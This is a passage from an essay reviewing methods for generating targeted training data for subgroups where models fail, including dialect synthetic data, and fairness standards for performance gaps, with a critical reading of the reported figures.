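Descriptions of clustered groups were no more likely to be correct when they fit most of the photographs in a group. Of those that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. Plumb and colleagues give an example that helps explain this. Suppose that a model recognizes 90% of zebras photographed with people. A clustering method designed to find errors may return only the other 10%. Everyone who looks at these will see zebras with people, and the model will seem to fail on all such photographs.

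The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the clustered groups. For one group, all three wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions.

The figures for correct descriptions are approximate because some are based on as few as 15 photographs, too few to measure a 20-point gap precisely. Johnson and colleagues also left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they couldn't find enough matching photographs, and these may include the rarest groups. The study didn't cover text. Reading a review takes longer than looking at a photograph, so seeing what 20 reviews have in common may be even harder. Several students said they would have liked more photographs that fit their description, to check whether it was right. Without such a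 check, a developer could easily collect new data for a group on which the model already does well.

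## Generating data for a chosen subgroup

In Targeted Data Generation, a method by He and colleagues, the developer tests a suspected weak group before anyone writes new examples for it. The developer retrains the model with some of the group's existing examples, then measures whether accuracy rises on the rest of the group and whether it falls elsewhere.

### The steps of the method

1. The developer clusters a labeled validation set and splits each cluster into parts.
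2. For each cluster, the developer retrains the model on its original data plus one part of the cluster, then measures accuracy on an unseen part and on the whole validation set.
3. The developer compares several ways of clustering by these results, picks one, and selects its clusters with the highest error rates.
4. GPT-3 writes new examples that resemble those in a selected cluster.
5. A person labels them, and the developer adds the ones the model got wrong to the training data.
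6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the updated model mostly agrees with a small model trained on the cluster alone.

Step 2 produces two scores. If M is the original model, M′ the retrained one and c the cluster, then

generalization in context = accuracy of M′ on unseen examples of c − accuracy of M on the same examples

interference in context = accuracy of M on the validation set − accuracy of M′ on the validation set

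If retraining raises accuracy on the unseen part of a cluster from 60% to 70% and lowers overall accuracy from 94% to 93%, generalization is 10 points and interference is 1 point. A random collection of examples should have a generalization score near zero, because learning some of them does not help the model with the others.

The check requires no new examples because it gives extra weight to existing examples in the cluster as a stand-in for new data. He et al. interpret a low generalization score as a sign that the model has either learned all it can from such examples or that they are too hard for it. But a cluster could also score low because reweighting adds no new wording, and it could still benefit from varied new examples. In the intent experiment by Stengel-Eskin et al., copying a few examples often failed for this reason.

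### Three ways of clustering

He and colleagues tried the method on SST, a set of film review sentences labeled positive or negative, and on MultiNLI with two labels, entailment and everything else. They clustered the examples in three ways. The first used general-purpose sentence representations, and the second used representations from the model they wanted to improve. The third was like the second but required all examples in a cluster to have the same label. The table gives the average scores in percentage points.

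| Clustering | SST, generalization | SST, interference | MultiNLI, generalization | MultiNLI, interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| General-purpose representations | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model's own representations | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Model's own, one label per cluster | 13.2 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 0.2 |

Clustering examples by the model's own representations put most of its errors into a few clusters, while general-purpose clusters scattered the errors and were hardly better than random ones.

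Single-label clusters score high on generalization because the model only has to predict that label more often. If a cluster consists of positive reviews that the model labels negative, retraining on half of them makes it more likely to answer "positive", which is correct for every review in the other half. The score therefore rises even if the model has learned nothing about the reviews. The retrained model also mislabels more negative reviews elsewhere, which shows up as interference.

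He and colleagues planned to choose the clustering with the largest difference between the two scores. On SST, this clearly rules out single-label clusters. On MultiNLI, the published averages favor single-label clusters, 4.1 points to 3.0, but for both tasks they clustered on the model's own representations without labels. They reasoned that label imbalance inflates the scores, which is sound, but it also means that the formula alone isn't a reliable way to pick the clusters.

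The check worked as a warning on a third task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Every clustering had very high interference, and generated data brought no tangible benefit in a pilot. The researchers read the clusters and found inconsistent labels. Annotators had marked "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" as duplicates, but not "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" New examples can't teach a consistent rule if the existing labels contradict each other, so He and colleagues recommend cleaning the data instead.

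### Generating and labeling the examples

Twelve people with experience of AI text generators each worked on one cluster for up to 90 minutes, two on SST and ten on MultiNLI. GPT-3 received sentences from the cluster and wrote similar ones. The tool ranked these by how strongly the full (global) model disagreed with a small local model trained only on the cluster.

When the local and global models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a person's label either corrects the local model on the cluster or reveals an error in the global model. Labeling stops when the models mostly agree, though they can still share a mistake.

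For the final training, the researchers mixed the new examples with random ones from the original training set so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned. They used two original examples for every new one on MultiNLI, where the clusters interfered with one another.

### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

The next table compares the method with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and with adding automatic paraphrases of the cluster examples. All figures come from a half of the validation data that was not used to find the clusters.

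| Training | SST, two clusters | SST, overall | MultiNLI, ten clusters | MultiNLI, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.45% | 93.77% | 60.57% | 93.46% |
| Group DRO | 80.37% | 93.49% | 58.57% | 93.46% |
| Paraphrases | 80.02% | 92.26% | 53.32% | 86.45% |
| Targeted data, one cluster at a time | 83.60% | – | 65.03% | – |
| Targeted data, all clusters pooled | 83.00% | 94.32% | 64.85% | 93.62% |

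Accuracy in the clusters was still low on this separate data, so they reflect systematic failures rather than chance groupings. Targeted data was the only approach that raised average accuracy in the clusters, and it did not lower overall accuracy. It was also the only approach that used new human labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain was due to how the tool chose examples.

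In a further test on SST, training on the existing cluster examples, without any generated ones, gave 80.45% accuracy in the clusters. In another, people and GPT-3 instead generated data from random starting sentences, and accuracy fell to 78.91% in the clusters and 93.17% overall. Generated and labeled text therefore has to target something the model gets wrong to be useful.

In He et al.'s MultiNLI results, the 2nd, 5th and 9th clusters had the same accuracy before and after training on the pooled data (53.57%, 55.56% and 68.75%), although the paper reports that every cluster improved. When each cluster had its own model, five improved, four didn't change and one got slightly worse. The 5th cluster reached 66.67% with its own model but gained nothing from the pooled data, while the 1st improved only with the pooled data. He et al. suggest that some examples belong to several clusters and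 that the patterns learned from some clusters conflict.

The gains may also rest on very few examples. The 1st cluster's accuracy rose from 51.85% to 59.26%, which fits 14 and 16 correct answers out of 27. In the 4th cluster, all five models' scores fit whole numbers out of 31. These sizes are inferred from the percentages, and they are hard to reconcile with the average cluster size of 88 that He and colleagues give. Larger multiples would also fit, such as 42 of 81 in the 1st cluster, but all five counts in the 4th cluster would then have to share a common factor. If the small sizes are right, the average gain of 4.28 points is about 11 more correct answers across ten clusters, compared with about 38 if each cluster has 88 examples.

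The overall gains are smaller still. On SST, a gain of 0.55 points on about 436 sentences means two or three more classified correctly, and on MultiNLI, 0.16 points means about eight more pairs. He and colleagues averaged five training runs, which evens out chance differences between runs but not chance in the choice of test sentences. Overall, these figures are good evidence that the added data did no harm, but weak evidence that it helped.

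### When one fix breaks another

The procedure with local and global models comes from *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023), which is mainly about what happens when several people correct the same model. Suppose a sentiment classifier treats any mention of Islam as negative, and someone adds neutral sentences with religious words. The model may learn that every sentence with a religious word is neutral, and then get "I love Islam" wrong.

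Khani and Ribeiro show how such interference arises in a model that multiplies three features by three weights and adds the results. When several sets of weights fit the data, training produces the set with the smallest sum of squares. In the subgroup, the first two features are always equal, and the only labeled example is (1, 1, 0) with the answer 2. A local model trained on this example learns the weights (1, 1, 0).

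The original data contain the example (0, 1, 1), also with the answer 2. Training on both examples gives the weights (2/3, 4/3, 2/3). The global model now gets both right, but the two models still disagree on (0, 0, 1), which is also in the subgroup. The global model predicts 2/3 and the local model predicts 0. If a person labels this case as 0, the only weights that fit are (0, 2, 0), and the two models agree on the whole subgroup. A search for disagreements finds this case at once, while random sampling might take a long time to reach it.

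Local models also serve as a record of earlier fixes. After each new fix, the developer compares the global model with the local models from all earlier fixes and asks people for more labels only where a new disagreement appears. Software engineers similarly rerun old tests after changing a program.

Khani and Ribeiro compared their method with AdaTest on the Quora question task, using topics that AdaTest's developers had reported as fixed. One fix taught the model that "not" plus an opposite keeps the meaning, so that "Is the exam hard?" matches "Is the exam not easy?" A second taught it that an added modifier changes the question. They trained models with and without the second fix and labeled 50 questions from the first topic that the two models answered differently. The second fix broke 24 answers and corrected 2 with AdaTest's data, compared with 7 broken and 5 corrected with data from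 their own method. In another pair of topics, AdaTest's data broke 18 answers and corrected 18, while theirs broke 9 and corrected 20.

These counts come only from cases where a model's answer changed, so they don't show how often a fix breaks something. Khani and Ribeiro also started from AdaTest's data and added to it, so some of the advantage may come from extra labels.

Another of their experiments shows how targeted collection can go wrong when the first examples are one-sided. The subgroup was product reviews that mention "battery life" or "my skin". In the starting examples, every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative.

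| Training | Accuracy on reviews with the same bias | Accuracy on all battery and skin reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| More reviews with the same bias | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| Generated reviews, chosen by disagreement | 94.9% | 94.5% |

A developer who tested on data collected in the same way would see near-perfect accuracy and miss that the model had gotten worse. GPT-3 soon produced reviews that broke the pattern, such as praise for a skin product, and the disagreement score brought them to the top. (A classifier with 98.6% accuracy stood in for the human labelers.)

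Choosing by disagreement helped much less when the researchers picked examples from an existing pool instead of generating them. On sentence pairs and product reviews, average accuracy was 0.3 points higher than with uncertainty sampling, a standard method that picks the examples the model is least sure about.

Some conflicts come from the users rather than the model. In a pilot study with four users, each eventually reached sentences they no longer knew how to label. Two users may also want different labels for the same sentence. The method can reveal such a disagreement, but Khani and Ribeiro have no way to settle it.

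### People and language models as teachers

In these methods, a language model writes examples and a person labels them. Lippmann and colleagues compared people with GPT-3.5 Turbo at both tasks. Each "teacher", human or model, looked at a classifier's confident errors, proposed an explanation, imagined a different kind of error, and wrote labeled examples of both kinds. The new examples amounted to 2% of the training set. To produce more errors for the test, the researchers used programs that swap words or alter letters without changing a text's meaning.

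Examples from the language model reduced confident errors by 23.4% on average, and examples from people reduced them by 21.7%. Adding corrected errors to the training data reduced them by 7% to 9%. Results differed greatly between tasks. The next table shows BERT's confident errors on texts with swapped words.

| Task | Before | Language model's examples | People's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 952 | 851 | 418 |
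| Is a film review positive? | 1,882 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 1,923 | 1,536 | 2,028 |

People did best on the first task and made the model worse on the last, which several of them had not fully understood. The language model missed that a program had changed the date "June 15" to "John 15", a Bible reference, but one participant noticed. The 168 participants cost $1,072, compared with $46 for the language model.

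Overall accuracy on unaltered texts stayed about the same, and the researchers report that the classifiers generally became less confident in their mistakes. Part of the reduction may therefore come from classifiers giving the same wrong answers with less than the 65% confidence needed to count. Lower confidence still helps if people review uncertain cases.

It is cheaper to have a model write the text and people check it. *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (2023) found that pushing a language model toward more varied text often led to wrong labels. In a simulation with ideal reviewers, correcting the labels raised the accuracy of models trained on the text by 14.4 points. Removing off-topic texts made no difference.

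### Adding rare grammar to the training text

More recent work tests targeted data on language models themselves. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) on 100 million tokens of web text and tested it on pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. It scored below 50% on nine of the 67 constructions.

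For each of the nine constructions, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the text with passages that a larger language model had written to include the construction. This came to about 3,000 relevant sentences. As a control, they replaced 1% with generated text that targeted no particular construction. They also report results for the same model trained on a hundred times as much ordinary web text.

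| Construction | Ordinary text | 100 times as much | 1% general generated text | 1% targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was himself that Tom blamed" | 37.2% | 36.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| "Only the guests Ann invited ever complained" | 20.9% | 57.8% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| "There is" with words such as "each" | 23.4% | 23.2% | 12.6% | 51.8% |

For two of these three constructions, a hundredfold increase in data of the same kind left accuracy almost unchanged, while changing 1% of the data raised it by 28 and 42 points. Llama-3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored only 49.6% on the construction in the first row, whereas about 30 targeted sentences raised the small model to 72.3%.

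Accuracy improved on eight of the nine constructions. It fell from 49.0% to 46.0% on the ninth, which requires the model to link a word like "themselves" to a distant noun when another noun stands closer, as in "The girls who met Tom hurt themselves."

The smaller gains are less certain. Some of the eight improvements were only 12 or 13 points, and general generated text, which should have had no effect, changed one score by almost 11. The generating model also worked from sentence patterns that define the test, so the trained model may have learned those patterns rather than a general rule. Targeting one construction sometimes lowered accuracy on others, although average accuracy generally held steady or rose slightly.

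### Targeted training of larger models

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to models that were already fully trained. The tool arranges benchmark questions in a tree of skills, from broad to narrow, and finds branches where accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. A language model then writes training questions for these skills. On a mathematics benchmark, training Llama 3.1 8B on these questions raised its accuracy 2.5 times as much as training it on the same number of general mathematics questions.

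That figure is for accuracy on the whole benchmark. It shows that targeting weaknesses is an efficient way to raise the average, but not that accuracy on the weak skills rose to match the rest.

A later comparison was less favorable to EvalTree. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, tested it against their own method, also called CRAFT, and against untargeted generated data. CRAFT groups the criteria that graders use, such as whether an answer cites the right statute, instead of whole questions. They trained four models in both finance and law, with about 1,000 generated examples each. EvalTree's average beat untargeted data in five of the eight cases, and CRAFT's beat it in all eight, by 0.3 to 8.4 points.

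Those averages cover very different results on individual tests. Here are the finance scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Untargeted data | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company filings | 21.8 | 21.0 | 12.7 |
| Calculations in a conversation | 32.3 | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| Questions about tables and text | 48.8 | 46.5 | 36.5 |
| Market sentiment | 71.8 | 69.4 | 82.1 |
| Central bank statements | 52.1 | 50.6 | 59.9 |
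| Environmental and social topics | 38.0 | 39.7 | 44.0 |
| Average | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |

CRAFT has the best average, but a user who asks about company filings would get a correct answer much less often from a model trained with CRAFT than from one trained on untargeted data. The main results don't include the models' scores before training, so they can't show whether any of the three methods improved the models. Gupta and colleagues measured transfer to other tests, which is a harder goal, but they didn't retest the weak skills they had targeted, so it's unclear whether those weaknesses went away.

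Generated data that doesn't target a known weakness does little to fix it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, had Llama 2 write about 1.8 million sentence pairs in the style of MultiNLI and trained classifiers on samples of up to 73,080 of them. They then tested the classifiers on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", where shared words suggest entailment but the meaning differs. They expected the generated pairs to make this weakness worse but found no consistent effect in either direction, and the original human-written data usually helped more or did less harm. When they selected generated pairs so that shared words always meant entailment, accuracy on the difficult pairs dropped toward zero.

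*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives a reason to steer the generator. Without steering, the generator tends to produce data on skills the model already has, so each round of training adds less.

### Subgroups that the generating model represents badly

All these methods assume that a language model can write realistic examples of the subgroup. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help a group that is missing from the generating model. This limitation matters most for dialects, where the generator may have the same gap as the model that needs fixing.

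The training text from which models learn a dialect may misrepresent it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined C4, a large collection of web text used for training. Annotators thought 51% of the texts they judged to contain features of African-American Vernacular English (AAVE) were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Such texts often exaggerate the dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models use AAVE's grammatical features less often than people do and tend to produce stereotyped content, though in a very positive tone.

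*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) reports more encouraging evidence. Evaluators judged model-written texts to be about as authentic as human-written ones, and sometimes more like something a Black American might say. Both findings can be true, because a few obvious features may be enough to make a text sound authentic, but a model trained on thousands of such texts also needs examples of the less obvious grammar. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) calls synthetic rewrites useful but "not unproblematic proxies" for what people write.

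*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) measured how much is lost by training on generated dialect instead of real dialect. Han trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on either real or synthetic examples of five Korean regional dialects. A program made the synthetic examples by replacing words in standard Korean sentences with dialect forms from a list.

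| Test | Before training | 8,600 synthetic examples | 26,600 synthetic examples | 8,600 real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into standard Korean, similarity to reference | 50.7 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 80.1 |
| Translation exactly right | 2.2% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 24.7% |
| Region identified | 24.7% | 63.7% | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| Writing in dialect, similarity to human text | 45.2 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 64.2 |

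Han expresses the result as a recovery rate:

recovery = (score with synthetic data − score before training) / (score with real data − score before training)

With the larger synthetic set, recovery was 91% for identifying the region but 64% for understanding the dialect, and only 42% by the stricter measure of exactly correct translations. Tripling the synthetic data did not improve understanding. A list of typical words is enough to identify a speaker's region, but not to understand what the speaker means.

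Han also scored the model's dialect writing by counting words typical of the right region, but every word on the scoring list was also on the list that the program used to make the training data. Recovery on this measure was 119%, which suggested that synthetic data was better than real data. When Han left a fifth of the dialect words out of the training data, recovery on those words fell from 102% to 26%, while the scores that didn't depend on the list hardly changed. A developer who generates data from a list of features and tests for the same features will mostly measure whether the model has learned the list.

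Han's program also took its word list from the real dialect recordings, so the synthetic data still depended on real data. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found that for languages with little text, models trained on 400 human-written examples did up to 10% better than those trained on generated ones. For languages with plenty of text, the difference was up to 5%. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven languages and narrowed the gap to as little as 5% in some settings. The best results came from showing the generator real examples in the target language and having a model revise the output.

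*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) points out that a developer without data from the target subgroup can't tell whether generated examples have worked or have introduced new biases. So even a developer who trains only on generated text needs some examples written by members of the subgroup, and kept out of training, to test the result.

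## When a performance gap is unfair

Everyone who writes Japanese uses verbs like *shaberu*, so a Japanese writing tool's extra errors on those verbs would affect all its users. The extra errors on AAVE mostly affect the people who speak it. The disparity ratio could be the same in both cases, but only the dialect gap leaves one group of people worse served than another.

### From a gap to an injustice

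In *AI Fairness in Practice*, an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) write that people understand fairness in many ways but widely agree that everyone has equal moral status and a right to equal respect and concern. Anti-discrimination law distinguishes two ways of violating this principle. Direct discrimination is treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule that looks neutral but puts members of a protected group at a disadvantage, as when a job advertisement asks for native English speakers.

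Accuracy gaps can resemble direct or indirect discrimination. In a test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude gave worse answers to a fictional Iranian user with little schooling than to a fictional American user with equally little, which came close to direct discrimination. A model that processes every message the same way but understands African American Vernacular English less well comes closer to indirect discrimination. Dialect is not a protected characteristic under the UK's Equality Act, but race is, and race includes ethnic and national origin.

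Whether a gap is unfair also depends on how much harm the errors do and whether people can avoid the system. A wrong answer to a logic puzzle does little harm, while an incomplete answer about voter registration can keep someone from voting. Someone who applies for a public permit can't choose the software that scores the application, whereas a chatbot user can try another product.

Developers are more to blame for a gap they could have reduced. If 1,000 labels would have closed the gap and the developer didn't pay for them, the people affected by the errors have a strong complaint against the developer. If nobody knows how to close the gap, their complaint is against whoever decided to use the system on them anyway.

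### Equal error rates and the worst group

A common standard, equalized odds, requires two error rates to be the same in every group:

false positive rate = share of truly negative cases that the classifier labels positive

false negative rate = share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels negative

A model can be more accurate overall for one group and still serve that group worse. In the census test by Chen and colleagues, the model wrongly labeled fewer women than men as high earners, but it missed a larger share of the actual high earners among women. That share has a margin of error of about 6 points, as large as the difference from men. The model's overall error was about 8.5 points lower for women. If employers used such predictions to set salaries, underestimates would cause the harm, so women would be worse served despite the model's lower overall error for them.

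Equal error rates can conflict with another reasonable requirement, that a classifier's output should mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose a filter catches 80% of hateful messages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in each of two groups. Half of the messages in the first group are hateful, and a tenth in the second. Out of 1,000 messages from the first group, the filter flags 450, of which 400 are hateful, so a flag is right 89% of the time. Out of 1,000 from the second, it flags 170, of which 80 are hateful, so a flag is right 47% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of conflict is unavoidable unless the classifier is perfect or the groups have the same share of positive cases.

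The worst-group standard compares systems by the highest error rate in any group. By this standard, a system with error rates of 4% and 8% is better than one with 10% in both groups, while by a standard of strict equality it is worse. The worst-group standard also has a flaw, because it ranks a system with error rates of 1% and 8% no higher than one with 8% in both groups.

### A failure that single attributes hide

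Both standards depend on the list of groups. Suppose developers test a filter on 2,400 harmless messages and know each writer's dialect and age. The table shows how many messages the filter wrongly flags.

| | Older writers | Younger writers | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAVE | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Standard English | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 180 of 1,500 (12%) | 190 of 1,900 (10%) |
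| Both dialects | 50 of 500 (10%) | 190 of 1,900 (10%) | 240 of 2,400 (10%) |

The filter has the same false positive rate for both dialects and for both age groups, yet it flags 40% of the harmless messages from older AAVE writers. That is 30 more errors than the average rate would produce. For the totals to match, the filter must also make 30 extra errors on messages from younger writers of standard English. That group is fifteen times as large, so its rate is only 2 points above the average.

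In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for a classifier that appears fair to each group but is unfair to combinations of those groups. In their example, a classifier labels people positive only if they are blue men or green women. The false positive rate is 50% for men, women, blue people and green people, but 100% for blue men and 0% for blue women.

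Their remedy is to set a limit for a very large collection of overlapping subgroups. For every group g in the collection, a classifier has to satisfy

α(g) × |FPR − FPR(g)| ≤ γ

FPR is the overall false positive rate, and FPR(g) is the rate within the group. α(g) is the share of all cases that are both in the group and truly negative, and γ is the most unfairness the developer will tolerate. In the experiments, a group consists of everyone for whom some weighted sum of the protected attributes exceeds a threshold, which allows far too many groups to list.

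The factor α(g) keeps tiny groups, whose error rates are mostly noise, from dominating the result, but it also weakens the definition's protection of small groups. If the harmless messages in the table are half of the test, the left side for older AAVE writers is 100/4,800 × 0.30, or 0.00625. The other three combinations give the same value, including the two that the filter treats best. This filter would pass if a developer set γ at 0.01, so a report has to give each group's plain error rate alongside the weighted one.

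### What subgroup fairness costs in accuracy

Kearns and colleagues train their classifiers through a repeated game. In each round, an auditor program looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, and a learner program trains a new classifier that balances accuracy against the violations found so far. The final system picks at random among the classifiers from all rounds, so two identical people can get different decisions.

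They compared this with a method that equalizes false positive rates only for single attributes, using four datasets.

| Prediction | Cases | Protected attributes | Did fairness on single attributes carry over to subgroups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | 1,994 | 18 | Partly |
| Passing the bar exam | 2,053 | 4 | Almost fully |
| Income | 2,021 | 3 | Partly |
| Students' course results | 396 | 5 | No |

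On the crime data, the game reduced the largest violation from 0.026 to under 0.005. For a group with an α of 10%, the gap would shrink from 26 points to less than 5. The classifier's error rose from 12% to 16%. On the student data, the method eliminated the measured violation and added about 2 points of error.

Kearns and colleagues call the loss of accuracy mild. But a rise in error from 12% to 16% means a third more errors, or about 80 more misclassified communities. Always guessing the more common answer would give an error of only 30%. They don't report which communities bear the added errors, so we can't tell from these figures whether the worst-served ones ended up better off.

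The auditor uses a shortcut that can miss violations, so the researchers also checked 400 subgroups exhaustively, using only the percentages of white and Black residents. At the start, 61% of the subgroups had a violation above 0.02, and the classifier wrongly predicted high crime more often for mostly white communities. By round 7, the bias was against mostly Black communities instead. After 1,301 rounds, no subgroup had a violation above 0.0028.

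All these results come from the classifiers' training data. A classifier may satisfy thousands of limits on that data and break many of them on new cases, especially if it trained on only 396 students. The classifiers were also linear models for tabular data, so the trade-offs for a language model could be quite different.

### Overlapping groups in language models

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on questions about two people who differ in race and in either gender or social class. In one story, a Black man and a white woman walk past, and the question is who was trying to buy drugs. Half of the cases include the information needed to answer, and in the other half the right answer is "unknown".

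When the story didn't contain the answer, five of the six models answered "unknown" to at least 99% of the questions about race and gender, and to 82% to 91% of those about race and class. Llama 3 did so for only 24% and 46%, respectively.

The next table covers stories that did contain the answer. It separates questions whose correct answer fits a stereotype from those whose correct answer contradicts one. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every answer other than "unknown" fits the stereotype.

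| Model | Race and class: fits / contradicts | Bias score | Race and gender: fits / contradicts | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 72% / 61% | 0.23 | 74% / 57% | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 | 76% / 58% | 0.31 | 83% / 94% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 79% / 67% | 0.27 | 91% / 98% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% / 66% | 0.27 | 93% / 97% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% / 67% | 0.27 | 92% / 99% | 0.99 |
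| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% / 67% | 0.28 | 90% / 97% | 0.97 |

On race and class, every model scored 10 to 18 points lower when the correct answer contradicted the stereotype. This is the study's clearest evidence of bias.

The results for race and gender are much harder to trust. The published accuracies imply that the correct answer fit the stereotype in over nine tenths of these questions, so a model that answered every question correctly would also have a bias score close to 1. The high bias scores are therefore weak evidence of the strong tendency to follow stereotypes that Boufaied and colleagues infer from them. Few questions remain to support the surprising finding that five of the six models did better when the correct answer contradicted the stereotype. For all six models, the accuracy on those questions also equals the bias score to two decimals, which may be a copying error.

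The study also shows how poorly some fairness measures suit small intersections. One of them adapts the size-weighted measure from Kearns and colleagues, and it never exceeded 0.03. If a group accounts for 3% of the questions, even a gap of 50 points adds only 0.015. Another measure, differential fairness, compares how often two groups get the same outcome and looks for the smallest ε that satisfies

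e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group i) / P(outcome | group j) ≤ e^ε

for every pair of groups. An ε of 1.11, the value for Gemini 2.0 Flash on race and class, allows one group to get an outcome three times as often as another. If one group never gets the outcome, ε is infinite. GPT-4o answered "unknown" almost every time it should have on race and gender, yet its few exceptions were enough to make ε infinite, while the size-weighted measure was 0.00.

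Boufaied and colleagues then asked 448 of the questions 20 times each. Of these, 112 had a negative slant and no answer in the story. Llama 3 gave a stereotyped answer at least once on all 112, GPT-4o on five and Claude on none. A model that guessed at random 20 times would also give at least one stereotyped answer to nearly every question, so Llama 3's result could reflect unreliability as much as bias.

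### Does noise make equal error impossible?

Some of a group's error may be noise, which remains even with the best possible predictions from the available information. Suppose this noise is 10% for one group and 4% for another. No model with the same information can get below 10% error for the noisier group, so making the error rates equal would raise the other group's from 4% to at least 10% without improving predictions for the noisier group.

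The arithmetic is correct, but Chen and colleagues accept the trade-off only if the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can obtain more information about the cases. Wrong labels can also be mistaken for noise, for example when annotators misread one group's messages at random.

Developers can rarely confirm that a model is close to the limit. Chen and colleagues used three methods to estimate an upper bound on the noise in the census data. The estimates ranged from 4% to 29% for men and from about 3% to 13% for women. Men were the noisier group under all three methods, but the estimates vary too much for a developer to use them to decide how large a gap to accept.

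An easier check is to compare two models that use the same information, since the noise is the same for both. If one has a smaller gap and no group does worse with it, the other model's larger gap wasn't an unavoidable result of noise.

The noise argument is weak for dialects and languages. Lin and colleagues used paired questions that have the same correct answer in AAVE and in standard English. In the moderation tests by Sabadin and colleagues, native speakers could usually tell hateful from harmless sentences in Hindi, while Qwen3Guard did little better than guessing, so the text contained information that the model failed to use.

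### Equality by making someone worse off

Even when noise isn't a problem, a developer can equalize performance by making it worse for the better-served group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this leveling down and argues that it doesn't directly benefit the groups that were worse off. The invented filter could meet every equality standard in this section by flagging 40% of each group's harmless messages. Errors would rise from 240 to 960, with no benefit to older AAVE writers.

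One reply is that equalizing usually does more than this. According to the same paper, equalizing recall (the share of positive cases a model finds) with the least loss of accuracy means raising it for the worse-served group and lowering it for the better-served one. The filter could also reach 10% for all four combinations. The total would stay at 240 errors, but older AAVE writers and younger writers of standard English would each get 30 fewer, while the two groups with a rate of 2.5% would together get 60 more. This is an improvement if being flagged 40% of the time is much worse than being flagged 10% of the time, as it probably is for someone trying to take part in a discussion.

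Another reply is that people sometimes compete. If two groups apply for the same jobs and a model overlooks good candidates from one group, its better accuracy for the other group gives that group's members an advantage, and lowering that accuracy can help the candidates who were overlooked. This doesn't apply to a chatbot's medical answers, because a correct answer for one user doesn't make anyone else worse off.

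Defenders of equality can also argue that banning the sale of products with large performance gaps gives companies a reason to pay for better data. If the only alternative is to make the product worse for most customers, a company will usually pay. This argument is plausible for commercial products but weaker for a public agency whose users can't leave.

These replies justify some losses for the better-served group, but not a loss that helps nobody. The worst-group standard never requires such a loss, so it is the better default where people don't compete. It can still permit one, because the better-served group's results don't affect it as long as they stay above the worst-served group's.

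### Measuring gaps without exposing people

Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law restricts the use of this information, which it classes as a special category of personal data. Other special categories include religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender, age and dialect aren't special categories, though a record of someone's dialect can reveal their ethnic origin.

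The conflict between finding failures and protecting privacy is worse for overlapping groups. Recording more attributes about each person makes it easier to find a failure like the one in the filter example, but it also makes the person easier to identify. Small groups need more test cases for a reliable result, and their members are the easiest to identify.

The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. The amendment has been in force since July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

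Article 4a also extends the permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. For these added groups, it applies only if the suspected bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Lawmakers gave the example of risk scores for public permits and licenses. The article especially emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as when badly served users leave and the next model trains on those who stayed.

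Use of the data must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply to everyone:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
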